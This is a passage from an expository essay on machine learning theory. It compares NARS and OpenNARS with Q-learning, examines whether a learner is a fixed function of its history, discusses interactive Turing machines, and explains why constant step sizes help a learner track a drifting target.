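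The first half of the claim follows from the mechanism, and the pump is an example. The second half needs more support, because a relation can keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts. Wang writes of NARS that "no converging is expected", and "expected" is the right word because he doesn't prove that the changes continue at any particular size.

Whether the answers settle depends on how the system is used. If it has only ever dealt with one pump that has a constant chance of starting, and its memory has plenty of room, its belief about that pump should settle as the counts grow. But if hundreds of other tasks keep pushing the belief out of memory, the system has to form it again from recent presses. The total evidence then never becomes large, so each new press continues to change the answer. This is similar to the coin program that remembers only twenty tosses, except that in NARS the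 competition between tasks determines what the system forgets.

Wang and Li's claim is therefore plausible for a system with a small memory and a varied, open-ended stream of tasks, which is what NARS was designed for. But the claim is too strong if it is meant to cover every run of the program.

### Better by what measure?

In NARS, the main measure of an answer's quality is its confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence and not whether the answer is accurate. The phrase "each of which is better than the previous ones" is therefore easy to misread as a claim that each answer is more accurate than the last.

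In Wang's Tweety example, the system has concluded that Tweety is an animal, with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.73. It then receives the statement that Tweety is *not* an animal, with a confidence of 0.9. The old conclusion counts as 2.7 pieces of positive evidence and the new statement as nine pieces of negative evidence. Adding them gives a frequency of 0.23 and a confidence of 0.92. If the new statement was a typing error, the answer has gone from right to wrong while its confidence has gone up. Further inference then lowers the frequency of "birds are animals" to 0.93.

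Accurate data can have the same effect when the source changes. The coin described earlier switches from 90% heads to 10% heads halfway through 10,000 tosses. A belief based on all the tosses has a frequency of about 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9999. A belief based on only the last twenty has a frequency of about 0.1, which matches the coin's current behavior, and a confidence of 20/21, or about 0.95. The first belief is nevertheless better by the system's own measure.

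In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that such a system should aim for the behaviour with the best prospect of achieving its goals, given its knowledge and resources. Wang rejects correctness as the standard because a judge applying it would have to compare the system's behaviour with future experience and ignore the limits on its knowledge and time.

This is a fair standard for judging whether an answer was reasonable when the system gave it, and the doctor who suggested an inhaler in the first year should be judged the same way. But under this standard, the improving sequence of answers isn't evidence of growing accuracy. NARS reports a new answer only if it ranks that answer above its current best, so the reported answers have to improve by that ranking, just as successive world records in the long jump have to get longer. We can find out whether the answers also become more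 accurate only by comparing them with what the pump does.

Even by the system's own ranking, a later answer to the same question may be worse than an earlier one. If Monday's question and the beliefs behind it are no longer in memory on Thursday, the system may start again with less evidence and report an answer with lower confidence than it did on Monday.

### Anytime algorithms and the missing argument

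Systems other than NARS can also improve an answer while the user waits. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a procedure that can give an answer whenever somebody interrupts it, and that gives better answers the longer it runs. A route planner for a delivery van might start with any route that visits all the addresses and then keep swapping stops to shorten it. It might return a route of 60 kilometres if interrupted after a second, and one of 48 kilometres after a minute.

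Wang argues that such a procedure still belongs to algorithmic problem solving. The planner gives different answers to the same problem, but only because the time allowed is different. If the time is counted as a second input, the variation disappears:

answer = F(problem, time allowed)

The planner is in effect a family of fixed algorithms, one for each time limit, and the time limit determines which one runs. Wang treats two other techniques the same way. In a randomized algorithm, the choice is random. In metareasoning, a program first reasons about how much thought to give a problem, and the result determines which algorithm runs.

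He then denies that NARS can be reduced in this way. It can give different answers to the same question even with the same amount of time, and it doesn't select from an existing set of algorithms. Its answers to a repeated question also don't form a probability distribution, unlike those of a randomized algorithm.

All three points are correct as long as the inputs are only the question and the time. But the reduction of anytime algorithms worked by adding whatever input was missing, and the same can be done for NARS:

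answer = F(question, time allowed, state, anything that arrives meanwhile)

Wang describes each cycle as a computation that takes the current memory and returns an adjusted one. A chain of such computations is also a computation, so F exists. If the cycles involve random choices, F returns probabilities, and somebody who put the same question to many copies of the system in the same state would see a probability distribution after all. The family of algorithms also exists beforehand in the sense that matters for the planner, because the design of NARS fixes what it would do from every possible state. So Wang's claim that his method cannot be reduced is wrong in this mathematical sense. He comes close to conceding this when he says that the processing is unpredictable unless one fully specifies the system and its environment.

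The reduction is still more useful for the planner than for NARS. A user can choose the planner's time limit, and its designer can measure beforehand how route length falls with running time. Nobody can do the same for the states of NARS. A memory of just 1,000 beliefs, each with ten possible levels of priority, has 10^1000 arrangements of priorities alone. The system's history determines its current state, and nobody can work out that state from the question.

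Using F changes NARS's memory, which is one of F's inputs. The next user may therefore get a different answer to the same question, so if a description leaves out the memory, there is no function from questions to answers. The planner stays the same after it finishes a route, so a description that leaves out its state loses little.

### What the experiments tested

The best-documented comparisons use OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a practical implementation by Hammer. ONA keeps the truth values and limited memory of the system described above, but isn't identical to it. It takes events from a queue ranked by priority and learns rules of the form "if this happens and I do that, then this follows".

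The usual contrast is with Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every combination of situation and action. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. Under suitable conditions, its estimates converge on values that give the best action in every situation, so it is a good example of a learner that settles.

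Hammer ran both programs ten times on each of four tasks, for 10,000 steps per run. Their average results at the end were as follows.

| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders (share of shots that hit) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong (share of balls hit) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop command (share of balls hit) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot (food items collected) | 91 | 87 |

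Only the first version of Pong shows a clear difference. In that version, a command to go left keeps the bat moving until another command stops it. Both programs receive only the position of the ball relative to the bat, so the Q-learner cannot tell a moving bat from a stationary one, and it never learned to use the stop command. ONA can use a window of recent events, and it learned to stop in seven of the ten runs. When Hammer removed the stop command, the difference disappeared. Giving the Q-learner the bat's direction might have had the same effect, but he did not test that. The robot result is less certain than it looks, because Hammer writes that Q-learning was slightly ahead at the end, while his table shows ONA ahead.

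A year later, Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, using seven standard tasks and ten runs of 100,000 steps for each program. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on the variants of Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. In the slippery variants, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. ONA learned to solve these, but Q-learning did not do so reliably.

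The Q-learner's settings explain part of this. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson searched for good settings, but used the single combination that did best on average over all the tasks. The Q-learner's rate of random exploration fell quickly with time, whether or not it had found a good strategy, and they acknowledge that other settings might have helped. In Flappy Bird, the Q-learner won despite what was probably a handicap. ONA received two measurements as a pair, while the Q-learner received one number calculated from both, so different situations could produce the same input. The paper's conclusion, that the two are comparable on average, seems about right. Its evidence is not fully independent, since Hammer, ONA's developer, advised the two researchers and proofread the manuscript.

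Neither comparison tests Wang and Li's claim, because each task's goal and rules stayed fixed during a run. The comparisons show that a program built on NARS principles can learn some small, fixed tasks about as well as a simple learner that settles. If anything, they suggest that ONA settles too, since Beikmohammadi and Magnusson observe that it reduces its random actions by itself once it has stable hypotheses and accurate predictions.

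An earlier experiment did change the right answer partway through. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) trained five learners to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right, and later restored the original controls. A learner passed a phase when it kept the pole up for an average of 195 time steps, about four seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts.

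Every learner's performance collapsed when the controls were reversed. According to the abstract, only ONA regained roughly its original performance when the controls were restored, which suggests that it had kept its old skill while learning the new one. An actor-critic learner found it harder to readapt to the original controls the longer it had trained with reversed ones.

This is the most relevant of the experiments, but there are several reasons for caution. Eberding and colleagues ran ONA only five times, compared with thirty for most of the other learners, because they considered it deterministic. ONA also had an extra action, applying no force, and its measurements were coarsely divided into 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 situations. The Q-learner had 2,592, and three of the learners worked with the raw numbers. The paper's discussion also complicates the abstract, since it reports that the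 Q-learner and a related neural-network learner reached the pass mark *faster* after each change. It describes ONA as exploring until it finds a fixed solution that is good enough. In this task, ONA seems to have settled on a solution in each phase and then changed it when the situation changed.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses ONA to check translations of reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese. It runs ONA for twenty cycles on each problem and converts the resulting frequency into one of three labels, one of which is "uncertain". The benchmark keeps a problem only if ONA's label matches the known answer, so this agreement can't be used to score ONA. The project does not examine whether ONA's answers improve with experience.

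### The price

Wang acknowledges that his method, case-by-case problem solving, lacks the predictability, repeatability and reliability of the algorithmic approach. Predicting an answer would require simulating the system's full experience step by step. The system also does not guarantee the quality of an answer or how long it will take.

According to Wang, a designer should not try to decide how the system will answer a particular question, because the answer depends on experience the designer cannot foresee. A tutor can educate the system by choosing its experiences, but cannot fully control what it does with them. Wang considers this loss of control neither good nor bad in itself, but unavoidable in an adaptive system with limited knowledge and resources.

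Wang admits that the system's potential for practical problems is difficult to evaluate because its ability depends on its experience as well as its design. A poor result may reflect a bad design or unhelpful experience, and a good result reflects a state that will have changed by the next question.

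## Whether the whole learner is a fixed function of its history

NARS gives different answers to the same question because its memory changes, but the program that changes the memory stays the same. The learner is therefore one fixed function if its entire history counts as the input. This is the strongest reply to the adaptive view. It is correct for every learner that runs as a program, but it implies less than it seems to.

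### How can a machine's rules change?

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He saw that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever its history. The rules therefore cannot change over time, which raises the question of what learning does change.

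He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He mentioned a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain it. Presumably he meant that Congress can pass and repeal laws while the rules for making them stay the same.

In the notation of the two equations, f and g are permanent, and the learned function is ephemeral.

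The whole-life function comes from applying g repeatedly. Write G for the state that a history leads to, and e₁, e₂, … for the successive experiences:

G(no experience) = initial state

G(e₁, …, eₜ) = g(G(e₁, …, eₜ₋₁), eₜ)

output = f(input, G(history so far))

In the last line, only the history and the input change over time. The construction works for any f and g, whether or not the learner settles.

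Turing does not fit clearly into either camp. He described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher", which sounds like the standard picture. But he also thought that a learned process never gives a completely certain result, because otherwise the machine could not unlearn it.

### Three scales of description

Wang accepts the whole-life claim. He describes NARS at three scales and finds computation at two of them. At the smallest scale, a single inference step, an explicit algorithm turns the current memory into an adjusted one. At the largest scale, the input is everything the system receives in its life and the output is everything it reports. Wang counts this as computation too, although nobody wrote an algorithm for it as a whole. At the middle scale, the input is a single task and the output is its result, and Wang denies that "computation", "function"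 and "algorithm" apply there.

The only reason Wang finds no computation on the middle scale is that his input there leaves out the learner's memory, which also affects the result. An ordinary sorting program is computation on all three scales because its answer doesn't depend on the lists it sorted earlier.

Wang uses the three scales to answer a familiar argument that computers cannot think: human thinking does not follow algorithms and computers cannot run without them, so thinking is not computation. Wang replies that proponents of this argument describe people on the scale of whole problems but assume that computers follow algorithms on every scale. On the scale of firing neurons or of a whole life, it would be hard to show that people follow no algorithm. Using the history-function reply to refute the adaptive view is a similar mistake, because the reply establishes a fixed function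 on the scale of a life, while the dispute is about the scale of a question.

Wang does not always keep to his own concession. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he writes that adaptation may be too flexible to specify as a learning algorithm and can only be called a process. But the working cycle of NARS is a specified algorithm, and repeating it on incoming experience produces all of the system's adaptation, even though nobody can specify that experience beforehand.

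Wang also imagines erasing the memory and restarting the system with the same "genetic code", meaning its inference rules and control mechanism. The restarted system would behave differently unless its experience repeated the first one exactly. Restarting the system and repeating its experience is also the only way to check that the whole-life function is fixed. When we call something a fixed function, we normally predict that the same input will produce the same output again. Within one life, the whole-life function never receives the same input twice, because every exchange makes the history longer. When the doctor sees her case in the third year, her history includes the first two years, so the function has received three different inputs and would count as fixed whatever her third answer was.

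### What it costs to use the whole history

Abel and colleagues build their theory of continual learning on the whole-life description. They define a history as a sequence of pairs, each consisting of an action and the observation that follows it. An agent is a function from histories to probabilities of actions:

agent: history → probability of each possible next action

An environment is also a function, which takes a history and an action and returns the probability of each possible observation. They see no real distinction between an agent and a policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

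The definition covers every agent, including one that ignores its history and always does the same thing, so being a fixed function of its history does not distinguish a learner from something that never learns. The definition also leaves out mechanism by design, although in practice mechanism is unavoidable.

Suppose an agent has only two actions and two possible observations. Each step then adds one of four action-observation pairs, so there are 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, histories of length 50. A computer reading a table of responses to these histories at a billion entries per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Any one history is easy to store because it takes up only 100 bits, but nobody can store a separate response for every possible history.

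A bounded system therefore has to compress its history into a state and respond to that state. A 40-bit memory has about 1.1 trillion states, so on average more than 10^18 of the histories of length 50 lead to each one. After two histories lead to the same state, the system treats them alike, even if the difference between them later matters. Much of the work of designing a learner is therefore deciding which histories can safely share a state. The program that counts every toss merges the 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty tosses into 21 states, one for each number of heads from 0 to 20. It can safely discard the order of the tosses if the coin's bias is constant.

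The whole-life function can be described briefly by f, g and the initial state, but anyone using it has to track the changing state or replay the history.

Observing the system from outside doesn't help much either. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He said he would "defy anyone" to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. The program was tiny by present standards and its rules were fixed, but he thought that knowing they were fixed would not help anyone find them.

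### Learning as switching between simpler agents

If every agent is a fixed function, a theory of learning needs another way to distinguish agents that stop learning from agents that keep learning. Abel and colleagues do this by comparing each agent with a set of reference agents, usually simpler ones. Their theory has four parts.

1. A **basis** is any non-empty set of agents. For a neural network of a given size, a natural basis has one member for each possible setting of the weights.
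2. A **learning rule** selects a member of the basis for each history. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, is a learning rule for the neural-network basis.
3. A basis **generates** an agent if some learning rule reproduces the agent's behaviour. After every history that can occur, the selected member must give the same action probabilities as the agent.
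4. An agent **reaches** a basis if there is some possible history after which one member of the basis behaves exactly like the agent forever, whatever happens next.

Their first theorem is that every agent, in every environment, has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it. Every agent therefore behaves *as if* it were searching through some set of other agents. They take the phrase "as if" from economists such as Milton Friedman, who modelled people as if they were maximizing something without claiming that people do the calculations. An agent is a continual learner, relative to a basis that generates it, if it never reaches that basis.

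The proof of the theorem uses a basis with two members, and a slightly simplified version shows how little the theorem requires. An agent has two buttons, A and B, and always presses A. The first member of the basis presses A after histories of even length and B after histories of odd length. The second member does the opposite. The learning rule selects the first member after even-length histories and the second after odd-length ones. The result is always A, so the basis generates the agent. But the agent never reaches the basis, because either member, if kept, would press B on one of the next two steps.

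An agent that only presses A is a continual learner relative to this basis, but not relative to a basis consisting of "always A" and "always B", because it has reached "always A" before its first move. The coin programs give similarly mixed results if we treat their guesses as actions and the tosses of a fair coin as observations.

| Agent | Basis | Reaches the basis? | Continual learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
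| Always presses A | "Always A" and "always B" | Yes, at once | No |
| Always presses A | The two alternating agents | Never | Yes |
| Counts the last twenty tosses | All constant guesses | Never | Yes |
| Counts the last twenty tosses | All programs that average a fixed number of recent tosses | Yes, at once | No |
| Counts every toss | All constant guesses | Never | Yes |

The last row is awkward because the estimate of the program that counts every toss converges, yet the program never reaches a constant guess. The definition requires exact agreement, and the next toss can always move the estimate a little. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions of "reaches", in which the agreement is approximate or holds only with high probability. Both changes are needed to separate the two coin programs. Approximate agreement alone would fail because a fair coin could in principle produce a run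 of tails long enough to bring the estimate close to zero. With both changes, the program that counts every toss eventually reaches a constant guess, but the twenty-toss program still does not.

The definition is also strict in the other direction, because an agent "reaches" a basis if it stops switching after even one possible history, however improbable. An agent that freezes if its first twenty coin tosses are all heads, and otherwise learns forever, is therefore not a continual learner, even though with a fair coin it freezes in only about one run in a million. Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent reaches the basis.

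### Does the choice of basis decide the answer?

An obvious objection to the table is that anyone who dislikes a verdict can change the basis. Abel and colleagues prove a version of this objection. A problem counts as one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents available to the designer ever reaches the chosen basis, as in their example of an environment that keeps switching at random among ten tasks. They show that, apart from a special case, every such problem has another basis relative to which it is no longer continual.

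The proof simply adds the best agents to the basis. The enlarged basis still generates every agent that the old one did, because a learning rule can ignore the additions. But each of the best agents is now a member, so it has reached the basis from the start. (The special case is the one in which the old basis and the best agents already make up everything available to the designer, which leaves no room for a larger basis that is still smaller than the whole.)

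The history-function reply takes this move to its limit. Saying that the learner is "really" one fixed function adds the learner itself to the set of things that count as fixed. If the basis contains every possible agent, every agent reaches it immediately, and no agent learns in the relevant sense. This is why the reply can't be refuted and why it provides no information about any particular learner.

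Abel and colleagues give two answers to the charge that their definition is empty. First, they conjecture that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" must rest on an arbitrarily chosen reference object. That may be right, but they don't prove it, and it would only mean that every such definition has the same problem. Their second answer is better. In practice, memory and computing power limit what a designer can build, and the design often supplies an obvious basis. Nobody would build the two alternating button-pressers, but an engineer who chooses a network architecture also chooses the possible settings of its weights, and can ask whether training should ever stop on one of them.

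This rules out contrived bases, but natural ones can still give different answers. Suppose one robot has a network without memory and copes with changing conditions by continually adjusting its weights. Another has a recurrent network, which carries activity from one step to the next. Its weights stay fixed, and it copes with the same conditions by storing information about the past in that activity. The two robots could in principle behave identically. But if the basis for each is the set of possible weight settings, the first robot never stops learning, while the second has already stopped. A language model with frozen weights is like the second robot.

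Whether a learner has settled therefore depends on what the person asking is prepared to hold fixed. That is a weaker result than a yes or no, but a purpose makes the choice non-arbitrary. A user who wants to write down one estimate of the coin's bias and discard the program should use constant guesses as the basis, and by that standard the twenty-toss program never settles. A programmer who wants to know whether the code needs further changes can treat the whole program as fixed.

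### Do interactive systems compute more?

Computer scientists have had a parallel dispute about systems that take in new input while they run. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. In its usual form, the whole input is on the tape at the start, and the result is what the tape holds when the machine stops. Wegner (1997) argued that this model cannot describe an airline reservation system, a robot or even a bank account. The same "check balance" operation can return different results, depending on earlier deposits and withdrawals.

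He used the term "interaction machine" for a Turing machine that can also exchange input and output with its surroundings, and claimed that the behaviour of such machines cannot be reduced to that of Turing machines. His main formal argument was that no finite tape can represent an input stream, because an adversary outside the machine's control can always extend the stream. He applied the claim even to a machine that only repeats its input, and pointed out that such a machine can use the intelligence of others. Someone who knows no chess can play two masters at once, copy each master's moves onto the other's board, and win half the games. Because the masters supply all the chess skill, the example is good evidence that a system's success can depend on its surroundings, but it gives little reason to think that a Turing machine couldn't copy the moves.

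Persistent Turing machines made the idea more precise. *Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (Goldin and Wegner, 1998) introduced them by adding a working tape that keeps its contents from one interaction to the next. *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation* (Goldin, 2000) calls them a "minimal extension" of Turing machines and recommends them as a model for single-user databases and intelligent agents. The machine reads an input, performs an ordinary computation, writes an output and waits for the next input. Its working tape holds the state in the two equations.

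*Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) proves that "amnesic" machines, which lose the contents of the working tape after each output, are less expressive than persistent ones. For example, a persistent machine can answer each input with the previous input, but an amnesic machine cannot, because it has to give the same answer to the same input every time. This result is a formal counterpart to Wang's remark about computers that reset their working environment after each problem.

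Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, use two constructions to reject the further claim that persistent machines can compute more than Turing machines. In the first, someone teaches a computer through a teletype (an electric typewriter connected to the machine) and records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, they feed the tape to a second, identical computer with the same initial program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. This is Wang's exactly repeated life, and Cockshott and Michaelson add that engineers have widely used such replays for testing.

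The second construction starts with a Turing machine that has separate input, output and working tapes. It changes the machine's rules so that, instead of stopping, the machine returns to its starting state without erasing the working tape. The machine then reads the next input with the results of its earlier work still on that tape, as a persistent machine does, but it is still a Turing machine, though it never halts.

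Wegner could object that nobody could have made the recording in advance, because the teacher's next keystroke may depend on the computer's last answer. That is true, and it is why the replay can't be used to predict the first computer. But this unpredictability comes from the teacher and doesn't make the first computer any more powerful. At each moment the computer has received only finitely many keystrokes, and an ordinary algorithm computes its next output from them.

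Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, reach the same conclusion from a more sympathetic position. They agree that modern networked computers do not fit the classical model and that the difference matters. But they argue that interaction alone only extends what a machine computes on from finite strings to infinite ones. To go beyond what algorithms can do, a system would need what they call "advice", outside information that no algorithm could have produced.

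In their example, the extra power comes entirely from the advice. For each program length, the advice supplies the program of that length that runs longest before stopping. To find out whether another program of the same length ever stops, the machine runs the two side by side. If the other program is still running when the advice program stops, it will never stop. Kugel's procedure, which prints "no" and then waits, could never confirm a "no" in this way. The advice is uncomputable, because otherwise the machine would be an algorithm for the problem that Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

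Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use advice to model unplanned changes to a system's hardware and software, such as those on the internet, and they distinguish this evolution from learning in the usual sense. Their result concerns what is possible "in theory", and it is hard to see how anyone could check that a real upgrade had supplied something uncomputable. A learner with a fixed, programmed update rule gains no extra power from interaction alone.

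The dispute is partly about what "expressive" means. Goldin and Wegner claim that persistent machines are more expressive than Turing machines under a definition that follows the computer scientist Robin Milner, and Goldin judges the machines by their streams of inputs and outputs. A Turing machine that runs once and stops has no such stream, so it could come out as less expressive. Cockshott and Michaelson ask whether persistent machines can solve any problem that Turing machines cannot, and the answer is no. Both results can be true, but the first does not prove greater computing power. In *Computational Completeness*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin still hold that the Turing machine is not a complete model of computation, and they accuse its defenders of trying to suppress new knowledge. Neither the claim nor the accusation answers the two constructions.

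A weaker claim still stands. *Interactive foundations of computing* calls functions "too strong an abstraction" because they leave out time and other features of the real world. One can accept this criticism of functions as descriptions without believing that anything exceeds the Turing machine. Wegner himself observed that a closed system whose behaviour is algorithmic can contain open parts whose behaviour is not, like an engine that becomes unpredictable when somebody removes a spark plug. At Wang's middle scale, one question to NARS is likewise an open part of a life that is algorithmic as a whole.

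Cockshott and Michaelson also grant Wegner's distinction "some practical validity", to the extent that it means a computer without input can produce only a limited amount of information. They measure the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Suppose a new computer has a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2^19 bits, or 64 kilobytes. If it receives no input, the information on the disk and in its output can never exceed the contents of the chip by more than one bit, however long it runs and however much it writes.

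The concession matters more for learners than for most machines, because the fixed part of a learner can be very short, while the information that determines its next answer may have come almost entirely from its experience. The bank account's rules for deposits and withdrawals also fit on a page and never change, and an auditor with the complete ledger can use them to reconstruct any balance. But a customer who wants to know whether she can pay the rent needs the balance, which she cannot work out from the rules alone.

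## When it pays never to settle

A learner can be a fixed function of its history whether or not its answers ever settle, so its designer still has to choose between the two kinds. A very small update rule is enough to work out when each does better:

m ← m + α(y − m)

Here m is the learner's estimate of a quantity, y is a new measurement of it, and the step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each measurement. If the estimate is 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 25 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 20.5. The program that counts every coin toss follows this rule with α = 1/n at the nth toss.

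### Shrinking steps and constant steps

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro worked out how the steps should shrink if a learner is to settle on the right value in spite of noisy measurements. Apart from some mild assumptions about the noise, two conditions are enough:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞

α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

If the steps have a finite total, a learner that starts with a bad estimate may never fully correct it. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the initial error shrinks toward half its size but no further. Each measurement also adds noise with a variance proportional to α², and this noise can die out if the squares of the steps have a finite total. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, since their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64.

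A constant step size α lets the estimate move any distance, but the squared step sizes also add up to infinity, so the noise never dies out. The estimate becomes a weighted average that gives recent measurements the most weight. With α = 0.1, the last seven carry just over half the weight.

If the quantity never changes, a constant α eventually gives a less accurate estimate than plain averaging. When the measurement noise has variance s, the expected squared error of plain averaging is s/n after n measurements, whereas with a constant α it levels off at αs/(2 − α). With s = 1 and α = 0.1, the errors after 1,000 measurements are 0.001 for averaging and 0.053 for the constant α. The second is about fifty times the first, and the ratio keeps growing with more measurements.

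### A target that drifts

Now suppose the quantity takes a random step between measurements, with an average of zero and a variance of q. This kind of movement is a random walk. The constant-step learner's long-run error, P, follows from what happens in one round:

1. The update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the gap between the estimate and the true value, and adds a fraction α of the measurement noise. The gap and the noise are independent, so the error becomes (1 − α)²P + α²s.
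2. The quantity moves, which adds q.
3. In the long run the error is the same in every round, so P = (1 − α)²P + α²s + q.
4. Since 1 − (1 − α)² equals α(2 − α), solving for P gives:

P = (α²s + q) / (α(2 − α))

A large α makes the learner track noise, and a small α makes it lag behind the target. With s = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Learner | Error with drift (q = 0.01) | Error without drift (q = 0) |
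|---|---|---|
| Constant α = 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Constant α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Constant α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Plain average of 1,000 measurements | 3.3 | 0.001 |

Plain averaging does badly under drift because it gives the oldest measurement as much weight as the newest. Its error is about qn/3 + s/n, which falls to about 0.12 after 17 measurements, then rises for as long as the learner runs, reaching about 33 after 10,000. A learner that runs only briefly therefore loses little accuracy by averaging everything.

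When the drift is small compared with the noise, the best α is close to √(q/s), which is 0.1 here. Calculating it requires a rough estimate of how fast the target moves. A designer who guesses far too low or too high can lose most of the benefit, as the rows for 0.01 and 0.5 show.

### Ten environments in rotation

Abel and colleagues ran the same comparison on a reinforcement learning task in which the problem changes abruptly. Their agent moves around a grid with walls and rewarding locations. The grid has ten versions, each with a different best policy, and at every step it has a 0.001 probability of switching to another version, so each version lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent observes its position but not which version is active.

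Both agents use Q-learning to update their tables of estimated rewards, and both pick random actions at the same fixed rate (exploration parameter 0.15). One keeps its step size at 0.1, and the other reduces it to zero over time. The agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs, which Abel and colleagues call "unsurprising".

Under the update rule with α = 0.1, 22 updates remove 90% of an out-of-date estimate's error if the new target stays still. An estimate that averages 1,000 old values needs another 9,000 updates to remove as much, and by then the grid will probably have changed several times.

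But the experiment leaves out an agent that keeps a table for each of the ten recurring grids and learns to recognize the active grid from its first few rewards. After enough practice, neither the tables nor the recognition rule would need to change. That agent might well beat the one with the constant step size, which has to relearn each grid on every visit. Abel and colleagues' basis for this problem contains only policies that depend on the current position alone, so it excludes any policy that also uses recent rewards.

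They are more cautious about when learning has to continue in their second example, classification. An agent labels a stream of objects and receives +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one. If a single classifier is right throughout, the agent can settle on it, even if some kinds of object become common and others rare. The problem is continual only if the changes mean that no single classifier is best for the whole stream.

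### A fixed world that is too big

Tracking could also help in a world that never changes, though this is less obvious. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build on what Javed and Sutton (2024) call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the real world so far exceeds any agent's capacity to represent it that it will seem to change unpredictably even if it is stationary. Sutton, Koop and Silver had already argued for tracking in such worlds in 2007. They reported that tracking could beat every converging method on a small stationary problem, and made the same point on a larger scale with a program that learned to play Go.

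A robot in a long corridor illustrates the mechanism. It passes 10,000 rooms, one per step, then turns round and comes back, predicting each room's temperature before measuring it. The temperatures never change, and each room's temperature differs from the next by a random amount with variance 0.01. The thermometer's noise has variance 1, and the robot can store only one number.

The best fixed number to store is the building's average temperature, which gives an error of about 17. If the robot instead updates its number with α = 0.1, the error is about 0.105, as in the table. The calculation is the same because the robot doesn't record where it is, so the temperature it has to predict drifts as it moves along the corridor, even though each room's temperature stays constant.

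The robot does better by settling if it has enough memory for 10,000 averages and a counter for its position. Ten visits to each room reduce the error of those averages to 0.1, about the same as tracking, and 1,000 visits reduce it to 0.001. But ten visits to every room take 100,000 steps, so the larger memory only helps if the robot also has time to visit each room often enough.

Tracking also depends on neighbouring rooms having similar temperatures. If the temperatures were unrelated, the last few rooms would not help predict the next one, and a robot that tracked them would do worse than one that always predicted the building's average. So when a world is too big for the learner, tracking is better only if what the learner has just seen resembles what it will see next.

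Nobody can test the big world hypothesis on every possible agent. For practical research, Elelimy and colleagues suggest imitating the real world's complexity by restricting an agent's capacity in an environment of modest size. This is sensible, but it gives the experimenter a lot of influence over the result. In the corridor, for example, the experimenter chooses the size of the robot's memory, which determines which method wins.

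### Settled in one sense and not in another

The robot runs a fixed program but keeps changing the number it stores, so it is not obvious whether such an agent has converged. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), by Abel and several of the same co-authors, proposes two definitions for agents with limited memory. An agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of internal states needed to describe its future behaviour can no longer fall. Its performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's internal state changes.

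The program that stores the last twenty tosses illustrates the difference. Describing its behaviour takes 2^20 states, one for each sequence of twenty tosses, because the program needs their order to drop the oldest. Any sequence can come up again, so this number never falls, and the program's behaviour has converged as soon as its memory is full. If the coin's bias is constant, the program's performance has converged too, since the same twenty tosses always give the same expected loss.

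If the bias keeps drifting, the same twenty tosses may lead to a good guess this week and a poor one next month. The program's behaviour has then converged, even though its performance hasn't. By the ordinary standard, its estimate hasn't settled in either case.

### Learning as finding a solution

Many researchers design agents to settle, even though tracking is sometimes better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* traces this habit to the field's standard model of a task, the Markov decision process. In this model, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent normally sees the state. Every such process has at least one best policy that never needs to change. A researcher who starts with a Markov decision process therefore assumes that there is a fixed policy for the agent to settle on.

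The word "dogma" alludes to the philosopher W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", and the paper notes that the word sounds harsher than intended. The paper also notes that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes an agent as always trying to increase its reward, which does not imply that the agent ever reaches the maximum.

Elelimy and colleagues extend the criticism to four parts of the standard approach: the Markov decision process as the formal model, the aim of producing a fixed policy or value function, total expected reward as the measure of success, and benchmarks that keep resetting the agent to a starting position. These parts support one another. Resets let the agent return to the same situations as often as it needs to, which makes it reasonable to look for one best policy and easy to estimate that policy's expected reward. They argue that continual learning has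 no separate test, because all past experience is training and all future experience is testing.

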